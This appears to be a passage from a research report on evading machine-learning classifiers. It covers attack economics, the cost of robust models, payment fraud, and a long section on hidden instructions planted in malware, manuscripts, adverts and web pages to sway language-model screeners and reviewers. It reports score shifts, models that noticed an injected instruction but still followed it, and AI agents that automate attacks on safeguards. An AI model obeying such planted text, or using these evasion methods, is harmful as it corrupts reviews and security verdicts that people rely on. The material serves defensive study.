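The attacker also needs to know who else has opened which records. With the complete access log, 77% of the forbidden requests and all of the cover requests escaped detection. With about 30% of the log, 70% of the forbidden requests and 25% of the cover requests did. That 30% is still about 24,700 requests a week, and a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of only about 140. An accomplice in the IT department could supply the rest, but could probably also bypass the detector altogether.

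Eykholt and colleagues believe that such assumptions have harmed research on defences. Reviewers expect a defence to withstand an attacker who knows all about it and can send unlimited queries. This standard leaves out measures that protect the system around the model, such as detecting a user who sends thousands of strange inputs. All 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM toolbox either change the model or filter its inputs. Yet an attacker who has to probe a live system is often easy to spot, because the probing looks nothing like normal use.

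The usual objection to relying on secrecy for defence is that secrets leak. The product tests give this some support, since the testers didn't need an accomplice or a break-in in either case. Proofpoint kept its model private but included the model's scores in email headers, and Google had published the weights of the model that Gmail used as an internal component.

The critique is strongest for a model used inside an institution, like the one in the hospital, whose outputs outsiders never see, and much weaker for a product that anyone can buy or download. The operator of an online service can hide scores, limit attempts and keep the deployed version different from any public one. The maker of an antivirus program that runs on customers' computers can do little of this, since every customer has the program and can test files on it in private. For this reason, Raff and colleagues consider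 a robust model one of the few workable remedies in the Cylance case, although they advise most companies against paying for one.

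## Hidden instructions aimed at language models that screen content

Some operators now screen content with a general-purpose language model instead of training a classifier for the task. The operator writes an instruction, for example to decide whether an advert breaks the rules, and the software places the advert's text below it. The model receives both as one continuous text, with nothing that reliably marks where the operator's instruction ends and the advertiser's words begin. A sentence in the advert that reads like an instruction may therefore change what the model does.

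An attacker who hides an instruction in an advert is trying to replace the model's task, so a single sentence may be enough, however bad the rest of the advert is. Padding spam with innocent words, by contrast, works only if those words outweigh the rest of the message. Some inserted texts give the model a direct order, while others supply false information that would justify the verdict the attacker wants, such as a note that a compliance team has already approved the advert.

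Hidden instructions are a form of evasion if they are meant to make a model reach a wrong verdict, such as that a program is harmless, a paper deserves acceptance or a candidate should get an interview. Many prompt injections have other purposes, such as making an assistant send out private files or buy something, and are not evasion. Text that makes a model abandon its analysis is a borderline case, but a malware author can gain as much from no verdict as from a wrong one.

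An attacker may not need a hidden instruction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI reviews science* that AI reviewers of scientific papers favoured prestigious institutions, marked down cautious wording and gave way to confident rebuttals that contained no evidence. Searching a paper for hidden text would not detect an author who exploits these biases.

### Malware with messages for AI analysts

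Malware analysts have begun to use language models to read the code of suspicious programs and explain what it does. Skynet, the malware prototype in MITRE's register, surfaced in early June 2025, when someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that Skynet's message told language models to forget their instructions and take on an unrelated task, as well as asking them for a clean verdict.

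Check Point gave the program to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their analysis. The malware looked unfinished, since it set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere. It also ran half a dozen conventional checks for the virtual machines in which analysts run malware, so its author was not relying on the hidden instructions alone. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Eli Smadja, a research manager at Check Point, called the malware "naive" but expected attackers to get better at the technique.

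SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a more serious program that appeared a year later, a backdoor for Mac computers that the security company links with high confidence to North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages, formatted to look like an AI analysis tool's internal notes. The messages report expired credentials, a full disk and repeated failures, to make the model treat its session as broken and stop the analysis rather than declare the program safe.

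SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on a model, so it is unclear whether they work. VirusTotal's conventional scanners had not detected the file when SentinelLABS published its analysis, but this is not evidence that the messages work, because such scanners don't follow written instructions.

SentinelLABS also mentions two cases from supply-chain attacks, in which criminals plant malicious code in software that other people build on. The security company Socket found that a program called Hades opened with a fake instruction meant to confuse AI-assisted analysis. The leaked code of another, Shai-Hulud, contained a string intended to stop Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, from examining it. Of these accounts, only Check Point's, on Skynet, includes a test.

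### Manuscripts with hidden text for AI reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences ask researchers to review each paper before accepting it. Many forbid reviewers to use language models for this, but some reviewers use them anyway. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that authors had hidden instructions for these models in manuscripts on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers before publication.

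Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts, one more than the newspaper had. The prompts were in white or microscopic type. Ten manuscripts contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, listing strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

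The true number is probably higher. A search for known phrases misses other wordings, and an author could hide text in the version sent to a conference but post a clean version publicly. Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers, which suggests that the practice may have been concentrated in computer science. It isn't known whether any of the 18 texts influenced a review, which would have required a reviewer to give the file to a language model and rely on the answer.

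One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the text as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who used AI against the rules. Lin replied that a real trap would contain a neutral or absurd instruction, such as one to review a different paper, whereas these instructions consistently favoured the authors. They would also have worked poorly as traps, because a reviewer who fell for one would have submitted a positive review that looked like any other. Lin did not accuse every author of deliberate fraud, however. The 18 manuscripts shared six wordings, so some authors may simply have copied what others were doing.

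In a 2025 statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) said that hiding text in a paper to obtain a favourable review was scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers were not allowed to use language models. It compared this to bribery, where an author who offers money is guilty even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. The statement allowed hidden text meant to detect AI use. Another large conference, ICLR, classed hidden instructions as misconduct in its 2026 policy, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026).

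In 2026, ICML's organisers themselves hid an instruction in every submitted paper that directed any language model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. They found violations in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. They then rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers, to penalise the reviewers' use of AI rather than any hidden text from authors.

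The ICML trap is the best evidence that text hidden in a manuscript can affect a real review through a language model. The 795 reviews it caught were about 1% of the total, but the organisers counted only reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and a reviewer who rewrote the model's answer could avoid detection. In tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. An author may find it harder to get a false verdict, because that conflicts with the job of reviewing in a way that adding a harmless phrase does not.

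NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also hid text in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed the text after converting a paper to another format, assumed that the authors had planted it, and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind when he found hidden text in a second paper. When reviewers ask about the text, the organisers have been telling them not to penalise the authors. Auer objects that the method treats reviewers as suspects, while Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers.

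### How far hidden text shifts a score

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, tested the wording Lin had found. They added it in small white type to the last page of each of 100 papers submitted to ICLR, then had five language models score each paper from 1 to 10 three times. They also tried an iterative attack, where a language model read the resulting review and rewrote the hidden text, for up to three rounds.

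| Average score | No hidden text | Demand for a positive review | Demand for a positive review and acceptance | Outline of the review | Best iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 5.93 | 6.97 | 6.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 | 8.94 | 7.71 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 7.73 | 9.86 | 8.45 | 10.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.58 | 7.84 | 7.19 | 8.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 8.45 | 9.61 | 9.05 | 9.95 |

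The simple demand for a positive review, which matches the most common text in Lin's manuscripts word for word, had almost no effect on GPT-5 or Gemini. The combined demand, which appeared in only two of the 18 manuscripts, was the most effective fixed text on the other four models but had little effect on GPT-5. On DeepSeek, it raised the scores of 96% of the papers by at least two points. An author who doesn't know which model a reviewer will use therefore can't predict the result.

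The iterative attack works like the query attacks on image models, except that the attacker changes English sentences instead of pixels. Zhou and colleagues found that text refined on one model could also work on another, so an attacker can practise on a public model. Scores were near-perfect for every commercial model except GPT-5, where three rounds of rewriting gained almost nothing over the fixed outline.

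Newer models seem to resist hidden instructions better, but not completely. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a test in which hidden text demanded a score of 10. This worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5-mini, which never gave a 10 otherwise, and in nearly 57% on the older GPT-4o-mini.

In May 2026, Li and colleagues published a test of 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 898 papers. They used a special font to hide an instruction. A person saw an ordinary line, such as a copyright notice, while software that extracted the file's text got the instruction. The hidden instruction raised a substantial share of the papers that the models had scored low to a score typical of accepted papers. The effect varied sharply between model families.

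An attack's high success rate can be misleading unless it is compared with the model's results without the attack. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports acceptance rates of up to 100% with simple hidden text, but many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without it, so the attack could raise their acceptance rates only slightly.

The effect of hidden text also depends on the operator's own instructions. When Lin explicitly asked a model for a negative review or critical comments, the hidden text did not change the answer. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu and colleagues (2025) added hidden text from real manuscripts to two rejected papers, and GPT-4o still listed weaknesses in both.

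All of these are laboratory demonstrations that end with the model's review. At a conference, an editor compares several reviews before deciding. The AAAI conference began giving every paper an official AI review with its 2026 meeting, but those reviews contain no scores and people still make the decision, so hidden text would have to produce a review that persuaded them.

### Web pages, adverts and job applications

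*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) provides the best estimate of how common such text is on the web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, then checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two other databases, both indexes of internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387.

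Very few of these were attempts to evade a screener:

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce nonsense | 8,469 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Promote a product or other content | 1,040 |
| Obtain a positive review | 502 |
| Promote a job candidate | 48 |

The table leaves out some smaller and unclear categories, and one instruction can have several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues identify search engines and customer-service assistants as the targets of most demands for positive reviews, so these demands were probably not aimed at a screener. The 48 instructions that promoted job candidates, on 40 pages, are the clearest attempts to influence a screening decision.

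That number doesn't show how many job applicants try this, because most people send their CVs to employers instead of publishing them. Lin mentions applicants who hid white text in CVs to deceive screening software, but doesn't say how many did so or how often it worked. A scan of public web pages also misses email and conference submissions, so it is a poor measure of evasion where screening models are heavily used.

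Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the page. When the models received only plain text, they followed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of trials. When they received the page's HTML code, which can reveal that text is invisible, the rate fell to 1.1%. Part of the drop occurred because long pages exceeded some models' limits and produced errors. Commercial models with unpublished weights followed the instruction in 0.6% of trials across all formats. In six trials, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

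These rates are much lower than those in the peer-review tests, but the tasks were different. Many of the web instructions called for bizarre output, such as random numbers, which is easy to recognise as unrelated to a summary. A request for a kinder review, however, fits the model's existing task. The web tests therefore don't show how often a hidden instruction would change a verdict.

The clearest attempt against a commercial screener involved an advert for "military glasses". *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advert. Its author hid text in several ways, including invisible type, encoded passages and text that appeared only after a delay, and repeated the command in several languages.

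In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a web page with hidden instructions meant to get an advert past AI review. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI advert review in a heading, but says in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against an advert checker in use. The page is good evidence of intent, but it does not show that any platform approved the advert. Unit 42 also found a personal website with hidden text telling hiring software to rate its owner highly, again without evidence that it worked.

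Attempts to get past content moderation made up 9.5% of the attacker intents in Unit 42's data. This is a share of what the company detected, so it doesn't show how common such attempts are across the web. Google also searched web archives and found that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Khodayari and colleagues, who point out that neither company estimated how common such text is overall.

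### Easy to copy and often easy to find

Hidden instructions require much less skill than most attacks on image or file models. The researchers who fooled Gmail's file sorter used the model's weights to choose which bytes to change, but an author who wants to influence an AI reviewer can paste in a sentence and colour it white. The text also needs no adjustment for each new paper or advert, and attackers do reuse it. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions they collected.

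A copied instruction may not work, as the differences between models in Zhou's test show. But a failed attempt does an attacker little harm if nobody notices it, so the attacker can include several versions, as the advertiser of the glasses did.

Hidden instructions are often easier to recognise than other evasion. A blurred logo on a phishing page may be deliberate or just a bad copy, but a scientific paper has little innocent reason to contain instructions for its reviewer. The instructions also stay in the file as evidence. Lin recommends comparing the text software extracts from a document with the text it reads from an image of the page. White type appears only in the extracted text, and the special font used by Li and colleagues would make the two texts differ.

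An operator can also show the model only pictures of the pages. Zhou and colleagues note that their white text would then disappear. This does not help against an instruction that people can see but tend to overlook, such as one in a page footer. Visible text accounted for 37.8% of the delivery methods in Unit 42's data. Using pictures also doesn't help if the instruction is in the image itself, as with the medical images covered in the healthcare section. A malware analyst can't leave out the code that the model is supposed to read.

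Searching for suspicious phrases produces many false alarms. Only about half of the 31,206 matches that Khodayari and colleagues checked were real instructions to a model. Google found that most of its matches were educational material about prompt injection. A filter that rejected every match would block security researchers along with attackers.

Zhou and colleagues also asked the reviewing models to look for hidden instructions, which greatly reduced the attack's success. But when they also told the model that wrote the hidden text to avoid detection, the attack regained part of its effect. A model that checks for hidden text still reads the attacker's words, so it is safer to use ordinary software to compare the extracted text with the visible text before the model sees either.

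## What attacks cost, what they earn and when a robust model pays

An advertiser can paste a hidden instruction into a web page in a minute, so the trick may be worth trying even if it hardly ever works. An attack that takes a specialist three months has to earn far more to be worthwhile. The company defending the model has to weigh similar trade-offs, because a robust model costs more to train and usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

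### When an attack pays

An attack makes money if

n × s × g − L > B + n × r

Here n is the number of times the attacker uses the attack, s is the chance that each use succeeds, and g is the gain from one success. L is the expected loss from penalties, such as closed accounts or a prison sentence. B is the cost of building the attack, and r is the cost of each use.

Suppose each success earns $100 and nobody gets caught. One attacker spends $50,000 on an attack that succeeds 90% of the time, but the defender blocks it after 100 uses. It brings in $9,000, so the attacker loses $41,000. Another attacker spends $500 on a crude trick that costs one cent per use and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. After 100,000 uses, it has brought in $10,000 and cost $1,500. The first attacker would earn only $1,000 more if the attack never failed, but would make a profit of $40,000 if the defender took 1,000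 uses to block it.

Reuse also helps explain how the specialists in the Shanghai case could charge as little as 25 yuan to get a customer past a face check.

An attack can cost very little per attempt. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* puts the cost of generating one personalised phishing email at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. Even at the higher price, $100 taken from one victim would pay for generating 25,000 emails. These emails are meant to fool people rather than models, and the figure leaves out other expenses, such as sending the emails and moving the stolen money.

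### Labour costs more than computing

Konstantin Berlin of Sophos pointed out that building a tool that produces varied attacks costs more than the optimisation. In the 2022 online exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, he also bet that if someone used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours and the attacker would have to rewrite the tool. The attacker would then pay B again after very few uses.

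A laboratory test supports the claim that optimising an attack is cheap. *GradEscape* (2025) describes a program that uses gradients to rewrite machine-written text so that detectors classify it as human. Training took less than 50 minutes, and the program then processed 100 texts in 105 seconds on one graphics card. It is also small enough to share, so other people could use it without paying to build it.

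Labour cost more than training in a 2025 red-team project. Windows Central reports that Kyle Avery, a security specialist, spent about three months and $1,500 to $1,600 in training costs on a language model that writes malware to get past Microsoft Defender. The model succeeded about 8% of the time. At an assumed $10,000 a month, Avery's time would have cost $30,000, about 20 times the training cost. Anyone can now download the finished model, according to *Training Specialist Models*, a post from Avery's company, Outflank. A later user would avoid nearly all of the original cost, although Microsoft can study the model too.

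In the same exchange, Battista Biggio, who helped develop the early attack on PDF detectors, replied that an automated search could still find blind spots in a complex product, and that the research had never aimed to bypass a complete antivirus system. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides were talking about different attackers. Sophos has to stop attacks that criminals repeat on a large scale, while many research papers describe a subtle attacker with a particular target. That attacker may use an attack only once, so the gain from one success has to cover the whole cost.

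### The defender's break-even point

Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one, using five quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked.
- p is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- z is the accuracy lost by switching to the robust model.
- c_n is the cost of an error on an ordinary input.
- c_a is the cost of an error on an attacked input.

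They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that no attack fools the robust one. The robust model still gets some attacked inputs wrong, but only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. The average cost of errors per input is then:

Ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A)c_n + p·c_a

Robust model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z)c_n + p(1 − A + z)c_a

Subtracting the second from the first gives the saving from the robust model:

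p·c_a·(A − z) − (1 − p)·z·c_n

The first term is the saving on attacked inputs, and the second is the cost of extra errors on ordinary ones. Setting the difference to zero and solving for z gives the largest accuracy loss worth accepting:

z* = p·c_a·A / ((1 − p)·c_n + p·c_a)

The formulas that Raff and colleagues printed in 2023 and again in 2025 contain two mistakes, a missing z and a minus sign that should be a plus, but their numerical example is correct. In that example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and all errors cost the same. This gives z* = 0.0095, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to do no worse than the ordinary one. At that accuracy, each model makes 5,950 errors per 100,000 inputs.

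If an error on an attacked input costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, z* rises to about 0.477. The robust model would be worth having even if it were right only 47% of the time. For a yes-or-no decision, that is worse than tossing a coin, and no company would deploy such a model. But the result shows how strongly the value of a robust model depends on the cost of a successful attack, which is often what companies know least about.

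Raff and colleagues' assumptions imply that, for a given loss z, a robust model helps least when the ordinary model is least accurate, because a robust model saves money only on attacked inputs that it classifies correctly. They write, however, that it helps most in that case.

Robust training also costs more. If D is the extra cost and N is the number of inputs the model handles before the next retraining, the robust model pays only if it saves more than D/N per input. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. Suppose an ordinary model costs $1,000 to train and the robust version costs 100 times as much. If every error costs $10 and the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy, it saves 4.5 cents per input in the example above. The company then needs 2.2 million inputs to recover the extra $99,000, and it needs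 that many every quarter if it retrains quarterly.

The multiplier comes from a 2018 paper and may be too high for current methods. Apruzzese and colleagues cite later methods that add little computation, but they ask whether those methods are also cheap to deploy.

### What robust training costs in accuracy today

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy with and without an attack but omit the accuracy of an ordinary version of the same model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. Where the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same design was known, the robust models were on average 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points less accurate, depending on the image collection and the type of attack. Compared with the best ordinary model of any design, they were on average 7.7 to 29.5 points less accurate.

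The following table applies the break-even formula to losses of this size. It leaves out the cost of training and assumes an ordinary model that is 95% accurate.

| Accuracy lost | Share of attacks needed if all errors cost the same | Cost of an attacked error needed if 1% of inputs are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.1% | 1.1 times an ordinary error |
| 4 points | 4.2% | 4.4 times |
| 8.5 points | 8.9% | 9.7 times |
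| 14 points | 14.7% | 17 times |

If errors caused by attacks cost the same as ordinary errors, even a robust model that gives up four points of accuracy is worth using only when more than one input in 24 is an attack. But errors caused by attacks often cost more. Raff and colleagues point out that an honest borrower who gets a loan by mistake may repay it, or a court may order repayment, while a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. It is therefore quite plausible that, for some systems, an error caused by an attack costs 17 times as much as an ordinary one.

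These averages come from image models that sort pictures into 10 to 1,000 categories, so they are only a rough guide to a spam filter. Many of the models are also old, and newer ones have lost less accuracy. Training Gmail's file sorter to resist ten-byte changes lowered its accuracy by two percentage points. If one attachment in 10,000 were such an attack, that loss would be worth accepting only if an error caused by an attack cost more than about 200 times as much as an ordinary one.

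### Where the assumptions fail

Attackers do beat robust models. The most robust model for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classified 78.8% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 62.1% of attacked ones, according to Bunzel. If q is the share of attacked inputs that fool the ordinary model and r the share that fool the robust one, the robust model pays when

p·c_a·(q − r) > (1 − p)·c_n·z

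The best ordinary model for ImageNet is 91.0% accurate. If all errors cost the same and every attack fools the ordinary model, the robust model is worth using only if more than 16.4% of inputs are attacks. The simpler formula puts this threshold at 13.4%. If errors on attacked inputs cost 100 times as much as other errors, the threshold is about 0.2%.

The leaderboard limits attackers to small changes, but real attackers can make larger ones. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2020 contest in which one group of participants built malware detectors and another tried to evade them. The winning detector combined signatures, machine learning and a layer designed to catch attackers probing the system. It stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the attack round. The winning attackers still got all their samples past every detector by embedding the malware in another program.

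Attacks don't always succeed against ordinary models, as the tests on commercial cars showed. If most of them fail, a robust model has fewer to prevent. Assuming that attacks always succeed against ordinary models therefore overstates the benefit of robust ones, as does assuming that attacks never succeed against robust models.

The attacked share, p, changes because attackers respond to rewards. Once a working trick becomes public, more people will try it. If p rises from 1% to 5%, the acceptable accuracy loss at equal costs grows from 0.95 to 4.75 points. A robust model may also discourage attacks, a benefit the formula leaves out. But discouraged attackers may turn to stolen passwords or forged documents, and the company then saves less than the formula predicts.

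A successful attack also costs some parties more than others. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of ransomware that gets past a security company's detector and locks a customer's computers. The customer may pay the ransom, while the contract or an insurance policy protects the security company. If the customer refuses to pay, the security company may even earn money by helping to restore the data. A robust model could therefore be worth the money to the customer but not to the company that would have to build it, unless the company expects to lose business over the failure.

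### Estimating the attacked share

A company needs an estimate of p to use the formula. Raff and colleagues recommend having people carefully check a random sample of predictions. If 300 randomly chosen inputs include no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attack-free inputs. The checkers also have to recognise attacks, which is hard if a forged document looks perfect.

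*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a more automated way to decide which attacks deserve attention. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the model, a particular attacker's access to it and the harm a wrong output would do. The software looks up success rates for similar attacks in published research, combines them with the owner's answers and ranks the attacks by risk.

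Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six applications, including an email security system, and report that its rankings agreed closely with experts' judgements, but this agreement is not evidence that the top-ranked attacks will happen. The published success rates may also be too high for working products, as they were for the road-sign stickers. The method can help a company decide what to test first, but its scores do not estimate p.

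### Cheaper ways to reduce the risk

Raff and colleagues believe that most companies can reduce the risk of evasion more cheaply by changing the system around the model. They suggest four kinds of measures:

- **Restrict access.** A service can require a credit card or a security key before it returns predictions. The barrier should be harder to get past than the model.
- **Add rules.** People can write extra checks that an attacker can't easily satisfy, and the company can reason about each one in advance.
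- **Retrain regularly.** An attack built for the old model may fail against the new one, so each attack has a shorter useful life.
- **Audit predictions and customers.** Besides measuring p, audits can expose odd behaviour. A translation customer who lives in France but tests many language pairs without French may be trying to copy the model.

A cheap measure that cuts attacks by 80% would reduce p from 1% to 0.2% in the earlier example. The acceptable accuracy loss at equal costs would fall from 0.95 to 0.19 points, which would weaken the case for an expensive robust model. Such measures also have drawbacks, including extra work for staff and inconvenience for honest customers. For the Shanghai tax platform, Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints or, better, registration in person followed by a digital key. Registration in person would have stopped the animated photographs, but every honest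 founder would have had to travel to register.

Retraining does little against short campaigns. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which half of phishing campaigns lasted less than 21 hours and 95% ended within 72 hours. If a model were retrained every quarter, nearly all of those campaigns would end before its next update. Retraining is more useful against a tool that attackers plan to reuse for months.

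Allagan and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to judge websites by features that are hard to fake. They scored each possible change to a phishing site by the effort it takes. A change that takes less than a day, such as altering a link or getting a free security certificate, scored one or two. Building up the site's age or visitor traffic takes weeks and scored four or eight. An algorithm then searched for the lowest-scoring set of changes that would make the detector accept a phishing page it had caught.

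Four types of models, tested on a benchmark with 30 features per website, were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate, but the median cost of evading each was only two units. Most of the lowest-cost evasions relied on the same three features. Using only eight features, chosen to favour those that cost more to change, did not raise the median cost because the set still included the security certificate.

In this test, a more sophisticated model did not make the typical attack more expensive. A model that learned to ignore the features that are cheap to change might do so, but leaving those features out would have the same effect without robust training. The costs are the researchers' estimates of effort rather than prices that criminals pay, so the ranking of features by cost is more reliable than the exact numbers.

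### When Raff and colleagues would pay for robustness

Raff and colleagues favour a robust model in two situations. One is after a break-in or leak, when an attacker may have the model or its training data and can prepare an attack in private. The other is when the company gives the model to its users, as Cylance did, and a determined attacker can take the software apart.

They also advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to assess their highest-risk models and make them more robust. These organisations face wealthy or persistent attackers, or have customers who would inherit any weakness in the models. They recommend that other companies include robustness in their long-term plans. As ordinary security improves, attacking the model may eventually become the easiest way in.

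This advice is somewhat at odds with their own classification. They call evasion by attackers with partial or no knowledge of the model "realistic", a category they define as one where a robust model would be an important defence. Their preference for other measures is therefore justified only if those measures work. They based the classification on their own judgement rather than on measured attack rates.

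### Falling attack costs and the case for worst-case testing

The main argument for spending more on robustness is that companies don't see all their losses. A company that notices only one attack in ten will underestimate p by a factor of ten. It may also record a successful attack as an ordinary bad debt or a missed spam message, and so underestimate c_a. Random audits help with both problems, but a sample is most likely to miss rare attacks with very large losses.

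AI systems have also begun to do the engineering that Berlin described as the expensive part. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of 51 published defences for image models and asked them to write attacks. The best agent broke 11 of them (21%), meaning it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model, so trying all 51 would have cost at most about $190.

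Many of the failures had little to do with the strength of the defence. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a programming library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Those results date from March 2025, and today's models are much better at programming. Carlini and colleagues also note that researchers had already shown more than 30 published defences to be ineffective, so a company that pays for a robust model may not get one.

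A year later, *Claudini* (2026) described AI agents that invented new attacks on language models. The agents received a library of existing attacks, a fixed computing budget and a program that scored each new attempt. They proposed a method, tested it and tried to improve on the result. Their best algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones at getting past safeguards and at prompt injection. The algorithms need access to the target model's weights, so they matter most for models with published weights and for companies testing their own models.

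*Mutate to Bypass* (2026) reports similar automation for malware. Its agents used a collection of proven techniques and feedback from earlier attempts to get past Windows Defender. They succeeded 90% of the time with the large model GPT-5.1, and 80% and 83% of the time with two small models that anyone can download and that cost 20 to 60 times less to use. The small models wrote more code that failed to compile, but another agent could repair it. The models mostly had to choose and combine techniques they were given.

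These rates are not directly comparable with the 8% from the 2025 project, which targeted Microsoft's business product, Defender for Endpoint. They also don't measure how long the tool would keep working once Microsoft had samples of its output. If Berlin's bet still holds, attackers would soon need a new version, but agents can write that too, so each rewrite costs much less than in 2022.

For this reason, *Claudini* argues that automated attacks should be the minimum test for any new defence. These tests assume the attacker knows more than most criminals do, but they account for the possibility of leaks. A reviewer of the study by Apruzzese and colleagues accepted defences built for attackers who can only send queries, but not defences that work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues called the distinction fair but added that a defence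 against a likely attacker is useful even if a perfectly informed one could beat it.

A company that runs a worst-case test need not buy a robust model, because a rule, a better choice of features or a limit on queries may fix the weakness for less money. Automation has made the test much cheaper, but robust training still lowers accuracy by several points on the standard benchmarks.

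## Finance: models that judge payments, loans and trades

Banks are among the few organisations that Raff and colleagues advise to make their riskiest models more robust. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 58% of firms reported AI projects for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk, including pilots. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that about 75% of British financial firms used AI in some form.

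The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a large bank whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day from payments and online banking. An AI agent there proposes new fraud rules for staff to approve and has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Banks are more cautious about letting AI make core financial decisions, and the FSB found little evidence of generative AI trading entirely on its own.

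### How a payment gets its score

Ant International, a global payment company, must decide on each payment within 250 milliseconds. According to *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), the company first applies fixed rules and blacklists. Its software then computes features from the payment and the customer's history, such as the total spent this month or whether the device is new, and a model turns them into a risk score. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fetching the history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds and running the model takes about 47. The company intervenes in only the riskiest 0.5% of payments, because interventions inconvenience honest customers.

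For eight weeks in 2026, Ant let its models score payments to small merchants without stopping any, and later checked which had turned out badly. The newest model had placed 29.8% of the bad payments among the 0.5% of payments it scored as riskiest, compared with 7.4% for the older model. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, stopping the riskiest 5,000 out of a million payments would block 298 of the 1,000 frauds, along with 4,702 honest payments. The newest model would miss the other 702 frauds whether or not the thieves had tried to evade it.

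### Thieves who adjust after a refusal

A thief with a stolen card wants the payment to look like the owner's, so most card fraud is attempted evasion. The usual methods need no mathematics. Thieves test a card with a payment too small for the owner to notice, or split a large sum into amounts they hope will stay below a limit.

He and colleagues found a related pattern in Ant's records, in which someone quickly tries several cards at one fixed amount, then makes more attempts at a lower one. The pattern appeared in 3.95% of the payment histories that ended in fraud and 0.25% of those that ended legitimately. Honest customers also try again when a card fails, so if one history in 1,000 ends in fraud, a rule against the pattern would flag about 63 honest customers for every thief.

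Han and colleagues describe a series of three payment attempts in which only the last succeeded. The second attempt used a new card on the same device. The third, made 120 seconds after the first, used a different card and a different device. The researchers interpret this as evasion, although a card can also be refused for lack of funds. Other fraudsters build up weeks of ordinary-looking activity on an account before they misuse it.

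*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the cardholder's past behaviour did not seem to influence how most fraudsters first used a stolen card. Fraudsters would need to see that behaviour to copy it, and a card number doesn't reveal it.

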